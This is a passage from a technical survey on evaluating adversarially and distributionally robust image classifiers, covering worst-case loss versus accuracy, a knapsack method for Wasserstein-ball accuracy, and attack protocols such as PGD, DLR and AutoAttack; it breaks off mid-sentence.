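Le and colleagues add a two-part illustration on CIFAR-10, with one part using real test data and the other using selected images. In the first part, they compared the ResNet-18 from their other experiments with eight other pretrained networks on the full test set. For each network, they used their own attack to find candidate altered images, then computed the highest error and the highest cross-entropy separately over those candidates. They describe one of the eight, model 4, as reversing the order because, at orders 1, 2 and infinity, it had higher accuracy than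 the ResNet-18 but also higher loss.

One reversal in eight comparisons is some evidence that the problem occurs outside constructed examples. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs, because all eight comparisons share the same ResNet-18 and the networks were not chosen at random. The loss figures are also rough, because the attack searches for the nearest misclassified image, where the two highest scores tend to be almost tied. A search for high loss would probably go further past the decision boundary, and it could remove this reversal or reveal others.

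The other part of the illustration shows extreme reversals. In each of the eight pairs, the model with the lower cross-entropy has an error of 100% and the other has an error of 0%, at every order. But each "data set" is a single unaltered image, which Le and colleagues selected because one network misclassifies it with a fairly low loss while the other classifies it correctly with a higher one. They also required that none of the candidate points gave either network a higher loss, so the attacker does best by leaving the image unchanged. These cases show that real networks can produce the pattern in the second theorem, but they don't show how common it is. It would be surprising to find no such cases among 10,000 images.

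A loss is called consistent if the worst-case error approaches its minimum whenever the worst-case loss does. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) studies this property for two classes and per-example attacks. No convex loss is consistent for every data distribution, and this includes the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The known counterexample is unusual, however, because both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so nothing distinguishes them. A classifier that gives a tiny negative score at the centre and a tiny positive score everywhere else is wrong on every input under attack, since the attacker can move any point onto the centre or keep it off. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong only half the time. Yet as the first classifier's scores shrink towards zero, its worst-case loss approaches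 log 2, the lowest value possible on these data.

Frank considers such distributions atypical. For data with a probability density, these convex losses are consistent whenever the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. This result is encouraging for training but of little use for comparing two finished networks, because neither is at the minimum and a guarantee about the limit doesn't show which makes fewer errors.

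### Attacks that raise the loss and miss the error

The choice between worst-case loss and worst-case accuracy also matters when evaluating a single model, because most attacks search for a high loss and then check whether the model's prediction has changed. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attack can find the highest cross-entropy within the perturbation budget and still miss an error within that budget.

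Their example has two input values, $x_1$ and $x_1'$, and three classes with scores $(-x_1', -x_1, x_1)$. The input is (0, −1), its correct class is the first, and the attacker can move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Within that distance, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0). The loss is 0.97, but the model still classifies the input correctly. A diagonal move of the same length leads to about (0.57, −0.43), with scores of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57). The third class now has the highest score, so the model misclassifies the input, but the loss is only 0.92. Cross-entropy depends on the scores of both wrong classes, so shrinking the correct class's lead over both raises the loss more here than pushing one of them above it.

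Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin for each rival class separately and keep the largest result. A positive margin means an error, so if the highest margin within the budget is positive, the attack has found an error, and if it is negative, no error exists within the budget. This is consistent with the second theorem, which lists the margin among the misaligned losses, because the attacker uses only the sign of the margin on each image. The misalignment arises when the sizes of the margins are averaged over many images.

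Robey and colleagues compared the two losses in practice by running ten steps of a cross-entropy attack and ten steps of their margin attack on ResNet-18 networks from seven CIFAR-10 training runs, at a per-example budget of 8/255. At the best checkpoint of each run, accuracy was 1.1 to 4.3 points lower under the margin attack than under the cross-entropy attack. At the final checkpoints, the margin attack was weaker on two of the seven runs, by 0.1 and 0.3 points. It runs a separate search for each of the nine rival classes, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. On nine leading RobustBench models, 30 steps of the margin attack gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time.

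Le and colleagues' ResNet-18 results support the same conclusion. A cross-entropy attack left 58.39% of the test images correctly classified, 2.85 points more than AutoAttack did, so it failed to find an error within the budget for at least 285 images. Some of these misses may be due to the search rather than the loss, since AutoAttack combines several methods.

When images share a perturbation budget, an attacker who maximises average cross-entropy or the average margin of error can gain by pushing an already misclassified image even further from the right answer. This uses up budget that could have caused a new error. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks Using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, design their distributional attack to penalise moves that mainly raise the loss of misclassified examples. Le and colleagues use a loss to guide the search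 for candidate points but count errors when deciding how much weight to move. An evaluator who maximises average loss and then counts errors may get a loose bound on robust accuracy.

### Which number to report

When users act on a classifier's predicted class, worst-case accuracy should be the main result, and the attack should target errors as directly as possible. Any worst-case loss should be found by maximising the loss separately, because the distribution that causes the most errors is generally not the one with the highest loss.

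Worst-case loss is still useful for diagnosis. If a distributionally robust model has disappointing accuracy under the matching attack, training may have failed to lower its own objective, or it may have lowered the objective without preventing errors. Comparing the model's worst-case loss with that of an ordinarily trained network helps distinguish these two explanations. The loss also matters when a later step uses the model's probabilities, for example to decide which cases a person should review.

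A low worst-case cross-entropy does guarantee something about accuracy. Every error costs at least log 2, so for any ambiguity set

$$\text{worst-case error rate}\;\le\;\frac{\text{worst-case cross-entropy}}{\log 2}.$$

A worst-case loss of 0.2 means that at most 0.2/log 2, or 29%, of the answers can be wrong. For two classes and per-example attacks, Frank proves a linear bound with the same constant when some classifier makes no errors under attack. At a loss of log 2 or more, the bound places no limit on the error rate, which is why the hesitant model can have a high loss and no errors. The bound also requires the true worst-case loss or a certified upper bound on it, so dividing the loss found by an attack by log 2 does not give a guaranteed limit on the error rate.

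## Computing worst-case accuracy from each example's distance to error

Worst-case accuracy over a Wasserstein ball depends on the model only through each test input's distance to error. This distance is the size, in the ground norm, of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input, or zero if the model already does. All errors count the same, so an attacker wastes budget by moving an input past its nearest error, or by moving it a shorter distance that leaves the answer correct.

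The transport cost rules out changing labels, so the evaluator needs only each input's distance to error and its weight, whatever the model's architecture.

### Moving the nearest inputs first

Suppose test input $i$ has weight $\mu_i$ and distance to error $d_i$, and the attacker moves an amount $m_i$ of its weight to the nearest error. Moving weight $m$ over a distance $d$ costs $m\,d^p$, and the total cost may not exceed $\varepsilon^p$. The worst-case error rate is therefore

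$$1-A_p(\varepsilon)=\max_{m}\Big\{\sum_i m_i \;:\; 0\le m_i\le \mu_i,\;\; \sum_i m_i\,d_i^{\,p}\le\varepsilon^p\Big\}.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load and may cut items into pieces. Here every unit of weight moved adds one unit of error, but moving it uses more of the budget when the input is farther from error. As Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) point out in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, the solution is to move the nearest inputs first until the budget runs out. If a plan moved weight from a distant input while some weight remained on a nearer one, moving the nearer weight instead would produce the same amount of error using less of the budget. Their result holds for general transport costs, so it covers every finite order $p$, with $d^p$ as the cost and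 $\varepsilon^p$ as the budget.

The same problem occurs in operations research, where the question is how likely a system is to end up in an unsafe state. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, state the solution in closed form at order 1 for N equally weighted points. Sort the distances from smallest to largest, and let k be the number of inputs that the attacker can afford to move completely. If k is less than N, the general-order version of their formula is

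$$1-A_p(\varepsilon)=\frac{k+s}{N},\qquad s=\frac{N\varepsilon^p-\sum_{i=1}^{k}d_i^{\,p}}{d_{k+1}^{\,p}}.$$

The remaining budget is enough to move a fraction s of the next input's weight to its altered copy, and the rest stays on the original. At most one input needs to be split this way, so forbidding splits would raise the accuracy by less than 1/N. That is under 0.01 percentage points for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, but it can be several points in an example with few inputs.

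### Two constructed models

Model A is an invented classifier with ten equally weighted test inputs. Their distances to error, in units of 1/255, are 0, 2, 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 18, 24 and 30. The budget is 8/255, so the distances moved can total at most 10 × 8 = 80 at order 1, and their squares can total at most 10 × 64 = 640 at order 2.

| Input | Distance | Running total of distances | Squared distance | Running total of squares |
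|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 56 |
| 5 | 9 | 21 | 81 | 137 |
| 6 | 10 | 31 | 100 | 237 |
| 7 | 14 | 45 | 196 | 433 |
| 8 | 18 | 63 | 324 | 757 |
| 9 | 24 | 87 | 576 | 1,333 |
| 10 | 30 | 117 | 900 | 2,233 |

A per-example attack succeeds on the four inputs with distances of at most 8, which leaves an accuracy of 60%.

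At order 2, moving the first seven inputs uses 433 of the attacker's budget and leaves 207. Moving the eighth requires 324, so the attacker splits it and moves 207/324 = 0.639 of it. The error rate is 7.639/10, so the accuracy is 23.6%. Without splitting, the attacker would have to stop after seven inputs, and the accuracy would be 30%.

At order 1, moving the first eight inputs to error uses 63 of the budget. The remaining 17 is enough to move 17/24 = 0.708 of the ninth, so the error rate is 8.708/10 and the accuracy is 12.9%.

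Model C, also invented, has one input at distance 0, two at 7 and seven at 8.5. The per-example attack at 8/255 succeeds on three inputs, so the accuracy is 70%, ten points higher than model A's. But the squared distances add up to only

$$0+2\times 49+7\times 72.25=603.75,$$

which is less than 640. An order-2 attacker can turn every input into an error, so the accuracy is 0%. Order 1 gives the same result, because the distances add up to 73.5 and the budget is 80.

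| Accuracy at 8/255 | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example | 60% | 70% |
| Order 2 | 23.6% | 0% |
| Order 1 | 12.9% | 0% |

The per-example attack ranks model C first, while both distributional attacks rank model A first. All of these figures are exact. Seven of model C's inputs need a change slightly larger than 8/255 to cause an error, so the per-example score counts all seven as correct. The order-2 attacker has a little change left over from the three inputs nearest to an error, which is enough to cover the extra half-step that each of the other seven needs. Model A has more inputs close to an error, but its farthest inputs need a larger change than the distributional attacks can make.

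The ranking also depends on the budget. At order 2, model C has the higher accuracy for budgets below about 6.0/255 and model A above that. Under per-example attacks, the ranking changes at 8.5/255. Both measures therefore rank model C higher at 5/255 and model A higher at 9/255, but they disagree between about 6.0/255 and 8.5/255.

### Accuracy at one radius and at every radius

Per-example accuracy at radius r is the share of the test weight whose distance to error exceeds r. As r increases, this accuracy falls at each radius by the weight of the examples at that distance. The full curve of accuracy against r therefore contains the same information as the list of distances, and determines the distributional accuracy at every order and budget.

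The link has a compact form. Let D be the distance to error of an input drawn at random from the test set. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) contains a general duality result, which for errors becomes

$$1-A_p(\varepsilon)=\inf_{t\ge 0}\Big\{t\,\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-t\,D^p)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here t is a penalty per unit of transport cost, like γ in the penalised training objective. Moving an input benefits the attacker only if $t\,D^p$ is less than 1, the value of one error. The best t therefore sets a cut-off distance $r=t^{-1/p}$, and the attacker moves only the inputs nearer than r. Every t gives an upper bound on the error rate, so the formula is useful for checking an answer. For model A at order 2, the eighth input sets the cut-off at 18, so t is 1/324. The formula then gives 64/324 + (7 − 433/324)/10 = 0.764, the same error rate as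 before.

If the distances are spread out smoothly, no input needs splitting, and the result is simpler still:

$$A_p(\varepsilon)=A_\infty(r),\qquad\text{where } r \text{ solves}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[D^p\,\mathbf 1\{D\le r\}\big]=\varepsilon^p.$$

Distributional accuracy at a budget ε equals per-example accuracy at a larger radius r. For model A at order 2, that radius is 18/255, where per-example accuracy drops from 30% to 20%. The order-2 accuracy is 23.6%, between these two values, because the attacker moves only part of the eighth input's probability mass.

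A single point on the curve gives very little information about r. A per-example accuracy of 70% at 8/255 means that 30% of the test weight lies within 8/255 of an error. If the other inputs are just outside that distance, as in model C, order-2 accuracy can be 0%. If they are very far away and the 30% are just within 8/255, it can be nearly 70%.

Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, had already proposed full curves for per-example evaluation, but for a different reason: so that conclusions would not depend on an arbitrary choice of radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that 12 of 22 recent conference papers on adversarial robustness gave results for only one radius. Those 12 papers' results, even if exact, are not enough to calculate distributional accuracy.

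#### When rankings can reverse

If one model's per-example accuracy is at least as high as another's at every radius, its distributional accuracy is also at least as high at every order and budget. This follows from the knapsack problem, because increasing an example's distance to error never reduces the budget needed to cause that error. A reversal like the one between models A and C therefore requires their per-example accuracy curves to cross.

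The error curves of trained networks do sometimes cross. Risse and colleagues compared small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under per-example attacks. An adversarially trained network had a lower error rate than one trained with a provable robust loss at a perturbation size of 1/255 (38% versus 43%), but a higher one at 4/255 (68% versus 57%) and 8/255 (92% versus 73%). These networks are weak by later standards, but a crossing does not require strong networks.

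Le and colleagues report results in which two CIFAR-10 networks change rank between the per-example and order-2 measures, and this reversal may be real. The networks share an architecture, but Xu and colleagues trained one in 2023 and Cui and colleagues trained the other in 2024. At 8/255, the lowest per-example accuracies were 65.84% for the Xu network and 67.84% for the Cui network, while the lowest order-2 accuracies were 40.76% and 35.17%. However, under the per-example limit, the search that produced both order-2 figures left 72.13% of the images correct on the Xu network, over six points more than the best search. It must have overestimated the distance of many images, so a better search could lower the 40.76% and perhaps remove the reversal.

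#### What a few radii can establish

An evaluator with per-example results at several radii can calculate an upper bound on distributional accuracy without running a new attack. A successful attack at radius r proves that the input's distance to error is at most r, so the bound remains valid if the evaluator uses the smallest tested radius at which the attack succeeded as each input's distance.

For the adversarially trained network from Risse and colleagues, an order-2 budget of 4/255 allows a mean squared change of 16, in units of (1/255)². The first 38% of the test weight fails at 1/255 and uses at most 0.38 × 1² = 0.38 of this. Another 30% fails at 4/255 and uses at most 0.30 × 4² = 4.8. The remaining 10.82 is enough to cause errors on at least another 10.82/64 = 16.9% of the weight, at a distance of 8. The order-2 error rate is therefore at least 84.9%, so the accuracy is at most 15.1%,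 compared with 32% under the per-example attack at the same budget. For the network with the provable loss, the same calculation gives an accuracy of at most 27%. Testing more radii would tighten both bounds, because the distances used in the calculation would be closer to the true ones.

A rougher calculation shows how large the gap between the two kinds of accuracy should normally be. Suppose the correctly classified inputs have distances spread evenly from zero to beyond the cut-off, and a per-example attack at ε lowers accuracy by a share δ. Solving the equation for r gives

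$$\text{order-}p\text{ drop}=\big((p+1)\,\delta^p\big)^{1/(p+1)},$$

which is $\sqrt{2\delta}$ at order 1 and $\sqrt[3]{3\delta^2}$ at order 2. Le and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 29 points under the per-example attack, so the formula predicts accuracies of about 21% at order 2 and 8% at order 1, and the attacks reached 25.19% and 12.89%. For a wide residual network by Wang and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a per-example accuracy of 67.46%, it predicts 35.2% and 21.8%, against 34.73% and 21.74% measured.

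The near match for the second network is partly luck, since all the measured figures are upper estimates and the spread need not be even. For the Xu network, the formula predicts 32% at order 2, more than eight points below the measured value. But it suggests that a 60-point fall at order 2 is not unusual for a network that loses 30 points under the per-example limit, so a large gap does not by itself indicate that training left many inputs just beyond that limit. An order-2 accuracy far below the prediction would be better evidence. Model C shows this pattern, since its δ of 0.2 predicts an order-2 accuracy of about 41% and the true value is 0%.

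### Why the distances have to be estimated

For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to error has a simple formula. Suppose the score is $w\cdot x+b$ and its sign decides the class. A change of r in every pixel value can shift the score by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights. In the largest-pixel-change norm, the distance of a correctly classified input is therefore

$$d=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

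If the score is 1.2 and the weights' absolute values sum to 40, the distance is 1.2/40 = 0.03, or about 7.7/255. For other ground norms, Ho-Nguyen and Wright replace the sum with the corresponding dual norm of the weights.

A neural network has no such formula. A ReLU network is linear only as long as the same units stay switched on. Within one on-off pattern, finding the nearest error is easy, much as it is for a linear model. But n units allow up to $2^n$ patterns, each with its own region of inputs, and the nearest error may lie in any region near the original input. An exact method has to search those regions or prove that they contain no nearer error. Gradient descent avoids this search by following one path, so it may miss the nearest error. Risse and colleagues describe the exact calculation as very intensive, if not intractable, for complex models, and used attacks to approximate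 their curves. Le and colleagues also treat computing the distances as harder than solving the knapsack problem.

If an attack finds an error at some distance from an example, the nearest error is no farther away. Using these distances in the knapsack therefore gives a valid upper bound on distributional accuracy. If every estimate is too long by a factor c, the calculated accuracy at budget ε is the true accuracy at ε/c. For model A, overestimating all distances by 10% raises the calculated order-2 accuracy from 23.6% to 27.0%, but leaves per-example accuracy at 60% because no input crosses the limit of 8/255.

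The search must also extend beyond ε. If an attack on model A searches only within 8/255, it finds errors for only the first four inputs. Moving them uses 56 of the 640 available, and the calculated order-2 accuracy stays at 60% because the attack has found no errors for the other inputs. A distributional test therefore needs attacks that search for the nearest error at any distance, even for inputs that pass the per-example test. Solving the same knapsack problem with certified distances, which are proven lower limits on the true distances, gives a lower bound on accuracy.

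## Running per-example attacks on a distributionally trained model

Most published tests of distributionally trained models use per-example attacks, and the searches that estimate distances to error work in much the same way. Good public code exists for these attacks, but they are easy to run badly. A badly run attack always overstates the model's robustness, because every image on which it misses an error counts as robust.

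### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic method. Under the largest-pixel-change norm, it repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^t,y)\big).$$

The attack starts from the original image or from a random point within ε of it. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit after four steps if its gradient keeps the same sign, and it stays there while other pixels keep changing. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of length ε.

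For a model trained with a Euclidean ground norm, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that. As a rough conversion between the norms, Bai and colleagues note that changing a third of a CIFAR-10 image's values by 4/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.5.

The step size must suit the number of steps. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 steps of ε/20 for the attack inside its training. If a per-example attack started from the original image with these settings, a pixel would reach its limit only if all 20 of its gradients had the same sign. A single gradient with the opposite sign would leave it at 18/20 of ε. Steps of about ε/4 let the attack reach the limit early and spend the remaining steps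 searching along it. Much larger steps make pixels jump back and forth between their limits. The simplest test of both settings is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls further.

Random restarts help when the result depends on where the search begins. An image counts as broken if any restart breaks it, so the evaluator has to combine the runs image by image rather than average their accuracies. If each restart has an independent 30% chance of finding an existing error, ten restarts have a 97% chance of finding it. But restarts do little when the gradient is misleading everywhere around the image, since every run then fails for the same reason.

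### The DLR loss

PGD on the cross-entropy loss can fail when a model is very confident. The gradient of the loss with respect to a rival class's score is the probability the model gives that class. If the correct class's score leads every rival's by 200, those probabilities are about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged and the evaluator records a robust prediction. Multiplying a model's scores by a large constant could produce this result without making any image harder to attack.

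The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence on scale. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. With $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ for the three highest scores (or "logits"), it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the denominator is the highest score overall minus the third highest. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all scores by ten gives −20/40, which is also −0.5. Apart from ties, the loss is negative for correct answers and positive for errors. It is defined only for three or more classes.

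DLR also directly targets the highest-scoring wrong class, whereas cross-entropy can rise without producing an error. Le and colleagues ran the same attack with both losses on a CIFAR-10 network that Xu and colleagues trained in 2023. Cross-entropy was stronger there, leaving 67.08% of the images correctly classified, compared with 68.89% for DLR. DLR was stronger on most of the other networks they tested, by up to almost five percentage points.

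### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack avoids the choice by running four attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD called APGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the DLR loss. APGD starts with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops improving, so the evaluator doesn't have to set a step size. The third, FAB, looks for the misclassified point closest to the original image. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses only the network's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless.

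Croce and Hein give two reasons for mixing such different attacks. First, one attack can fail dramatically on some classifiers, but in their experience at least one of the others always worked. Second, two attacks with the same overall success rate may succeed on different images. If each breaks 40 out of 100 images and 36 of those are the same, together they break 44. Croce and Hein also kept all settings fixed across data sets, models and norms, which stops researchers from making their own defence look stronger by tuning the attack or neglecting to tune it.

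Le and colleagues' results for three ResNet-18 networks indicate roughly how much the ensemble adds. The minimum-margin attack in the third row is a newer method that, like DLR, targets the gap between the correct class and competing classes.

| Accuracy left by each per-example attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 58.39% | 33.55% | 29.36% |
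| APGD with DLR | 57.61% | 28.85% | 27.34% |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.01% | 27.90% | 25.66% |
| AutoAttack | 55.54% | 27.68% | 25.26% |

Using only the cross-entropy attack would have overstated robustness by 2.9 to 5.9 points. The minimum-margin attack came within half a point of AutoAttack on all three data sets and took two to five minutes on one H100 GPU, while AutoAttack took 45 to 104 minutes. It therefore seems sensible to use the minimum-margin attack for routine checks during development and AutoAttack for the final figure.

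RobustBench fixes the rest of the protocol: the test images, the ground norm and the budget. For CIFAR-10, the budget is 8/255 under the largest-pixel-change norm or 0.5 under the Euclidean norm. For ImageNet, the test images are 5,000 validation images. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defences on the RobustBench leaderboard. Each entry lists the accuracy under AutoAttack, which is only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. It also lists a "best known" accuracy, which may be lower if another attack did better.

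RobustBench also distributes the networks, so researchers use it as a source of models to attack. The current version of Le and colleagues' paper includes an ImageNet network from a 2026 publication by Xu and colleagues. That network kept 60.02% accuracy at 4/255 under the minimum-margin attack. The best CIFAR-10 network that Le and colleagues tested, from a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues, kept 73.82% at 8/255. The RobustBench scores that these papers use are all per-example. In 2023, Bai and colleagues wanted to compare the listed networks under a shared budget, but they found no benchmark attack for this and had to write their own.

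### Attacks that look for the nearest error

Running PGD at a fixed ε shows only whether it finds a change within ε that causes an error on each image. Minimum-distance attacks return the smallest such change they can find at any distance, and distributional accuracy depends on the size of that change.

FAB treats the classifier as linear around the current point and steps towards the nearest point on the resulting decision boundary, with a bias towards the original image. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) is a Euclidean attack that adjusts its own perturbation budget. After each gradient step, it places the perturbed image on a sphere around the original. The next sphere is slightly smaller if the model currently misclassifies the image and slightly larger if it doesn't. The search therefore stays near the decision boundary, and the attack keeps the misclassified image closest to the original.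 Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attacks extend the same idea to other norms, including the largest pixel change.

The largest pixel change in an error that DDN finds is usually a loose upper bound on the L∞ distance to the nearest error, because DDN minimizes Euclidean distance, which can allow large changes to a few pixels.

After a fixed-budget attack finds an error, an evaluator can also use bisection to find one closer to the original image. The evaluator tests the midpoint of the straight line between the original image and the error, keeps the half whose ends have different outcomes, and repeats. Le and colleagues used twelve rounds, which locate a boundary crossing to within 1/4,096 of the line's length. This takes very little computation, but the nearest error may not lie on that line.

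The two kinds of search have different strengths. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Le and colleagues' nearest-error search left per-example accuracy at 58.54%, three points higher than AutoAttack did, but it gave the lowest accuracy of any search at orders 1 and 2. Slightly overestimating an image's distance to an error rarely changes a per-example result but wastes part of a shared budget, whereas failing completely on an image just inside the limit makes a per-example attack miss an error. An evaluator who wants both per-example and distributional accuracy should run both kinds of attack and keep the shortest distance found for each image.

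### The TRADES network under two attacks

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained a well-known CIFAR-10 network with TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for changes in the network's output within ε of each image. The network classifies 84.92% of clean images correctly. Bai and colleagues (2025) report a per-example accuracy of 57.05% at ε = 8/255, using 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. The AutoAttack figure from RobustBench, which Bai and colleagues reproduced in 2023, is 53.08%, so PGD failed to find errors on at least 397 of the 10,000 test images.

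The same comparison is possible for two other networks in the 2025 paper.

| Network | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (TRADES) | 57.05% | 53.08% | 3.97 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020, with extra data | 66.44% | 62.80% | 3.64 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023, with synthetic data | 70.62% | 67.31% | 3.31 |

The weaker attack overstates robustness by a similar amount for all three networks, so it still ranks them correctly. But the gaps between these networks are several points wide, and smaller improvements are harder to judge. After Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the TRADES network against distributional attacks, its accuracy under the 20-step attack rose by just under three points, which is less than the attack's known error on the original network. The gain may well be real, but the fine-tuned network could also have become harder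 for this attack without becoming more robust. Running AutoAttack on both versions would resolve most of the uncertainty.

Using too few attack steps overstates accuracy more at larger radii. Bai and colleagues compared a one-step attack with a 50-step reference. On a network by Engstrom and colleagues, the one-step attack overstated accuracy by about 0.9 points at a radius of 2/255 and 2.3 points at 4/255. A step count that suffices at a small radius may therefore be too low at a large one, so the evaluator should repeat the step-doubling test at the largest radius used.

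### Hidden gradients and attacks that do not fit the defence

Some defences make a model's errors hard to find by following gradients but don't remove them. The confident model with rounded-off probabilities is one example. A model may also round its input to a few brightness levels, so its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, or add random noise, so the gradient points in a different direction each time it is computed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on these effects. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

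Their remedies depend on the defence. For a rounding step, the attacker runs the real model forwards but computes the gradient as if the step were smooth. For random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Attacks designed around the workings of one defence are called adaptive attacks, and they take some care to design well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences, even though most of the developers had tried to run adaptive attacks themselves.

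Distributionally trained models are less prone to this problem than many other defences. Their training changes only the weights, so the attacker usually has no rounding or noise to get around. The smooth activation functions that Sinha and colleagues' method requires make gradients more informative, if anything. The more likely danger is that the model has learned to resist only the attack used in its training, as with the single-step defences that Dong and colleagues mention. The test attack should therefore differ from the training attack in its loss, starting points and step sizes, and at least one attack should not use gradients.

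*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) collects many of the usual checks. The following need little enough compute to run on every model.

| Check | Expected result | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy barely changes | The attack stops too early |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps break more images | Misleading gradients or a bad step size |
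| Raise the budget | Accuracy never rises | The search gets stuck |
| Raise the budget to 0.5 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10% | The attack is failing badly |
| Add an attack without gradients | It breaks few or no further images | Hidden gradients |
| Count images with a gradient of exactly zero | None, or very few | Rounded-off probabilities |
| Attack with errors found on a similar model | They break few or no further images | Hidden gradients |

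The 10% limit in the fourth row holds because a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. A deterministic model gives that square a single label, which is right for only one of the ten equally common classes. If the model still classifies 25% of the images correctly under PGD at this budget, the attack has missed errors on at least 15% of the test set, and its results at smaller budgets are also suspect.

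A large gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is another warning sign. Bai and colleagues excluded one network by Ding and colleagues from their main comparison because the two attacks gave such different accuracies. Excluding it is reasonable in a survey of 60 networks, where one outlier could distort the averages, but someone evaluating a single model should report the lower accuracy and look for the cause of the gap.

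An attack can pass all these checks and still miss errors, because the checks detect only known kinds of failure. Ruling out missed errors requires a certificate.

### How researchers have tested distributionally trained models

Bai and colleagues are broadly right that earlier work tested distributional training with per-example attacks. Sinha and colleagues attacked their MNIST networks with PGD in both the Euclidean and the largest-pixel-change norm, over a range of budgets. They also estimated the worst-case loss over distributions near the test set, to compare it with their certificate, so the claim holds for their error rates but not for everything they measured. Staib and Jegelka also used per-example attacks to compare their networks on MNIST.

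Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* that PGD training, TRADES and a related method, MART, are special cases of one Wasserstein objective, and derived new versions of all three. They, too, tested the resulting networks with per-example attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. Their results therefore show whether the new versions do better on the usual benchmark, but not whether they resist an adversary who shares a budget across images, even though the objective was meant to cover that adversary.

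The 2025 paper by Bai and colleagues goes further by applying both kinds of test to every network at the same budget of 8/255. Both attacks take 20 steps. The distributional attack maximises a variant of DLR that the training attack also uses, while the per-example attack maximises cross-entropy, which the training attack does not use. The per-example test is therefore more independent of training. Bai and colleagues do not report AutoAttack results for the fine-tuned networks, so the absolute per-example figures are probably several points too high.

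### When the per-example test is fair

A per-example test is fair for any claim about per-example robustness. For a model trained over a finite-order ball, it also shows whether the model lost protection against per-example attackers, the more common kind.

If per-example attacks are the only test of distributional training, they can overstate the robustness of a model whose errors lie just outside ε, like the invented model C. They can also miss a real gain against a shared budget if training has moved many errors from just beyond ε to much farther away without changing per-example accuracy at ε.

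Two networks in the 2023 data of Bai and colleagues show how much a single per-example score may leave out. At 8/255, their AutoAttack accuracies are nearly equal, at 51.56% for a network from 2020 and 51.06% for one from 2021. Under a distributional attack of order 2 with the same budget, the first keeps 29.66% and the second 42.91%. Both order-2 figures are upper estimates, and a stronger attack might shrink the 13-point gap. But the per-example results at smaller radii hint at the difference. Between 4/255 and 8/255, the first network's accuracy falls by 20.1 points and the second's by 15.6. If those slopes continued, the second network would overtake the first just beyond 8/255, where the benchmark stops.

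### Testing at several radii

The better practice is to report per-example accuracy at several radii, including some well above ε, because the full curve determines distributional accuracy. Results up to ε cover surprisingly little of what a distributional attacker can do. For the TRADES network, Bai and colleagues give accuracies of 78.96% at 2/255 and 71.15% at 4/255, both from 50-step PGD, in addition to the AutoAttack figure of 53.08% at 8/255. In units of (1/255)², the order-2 budget is 64. Breaking every image that fails by 8/255 uses at most

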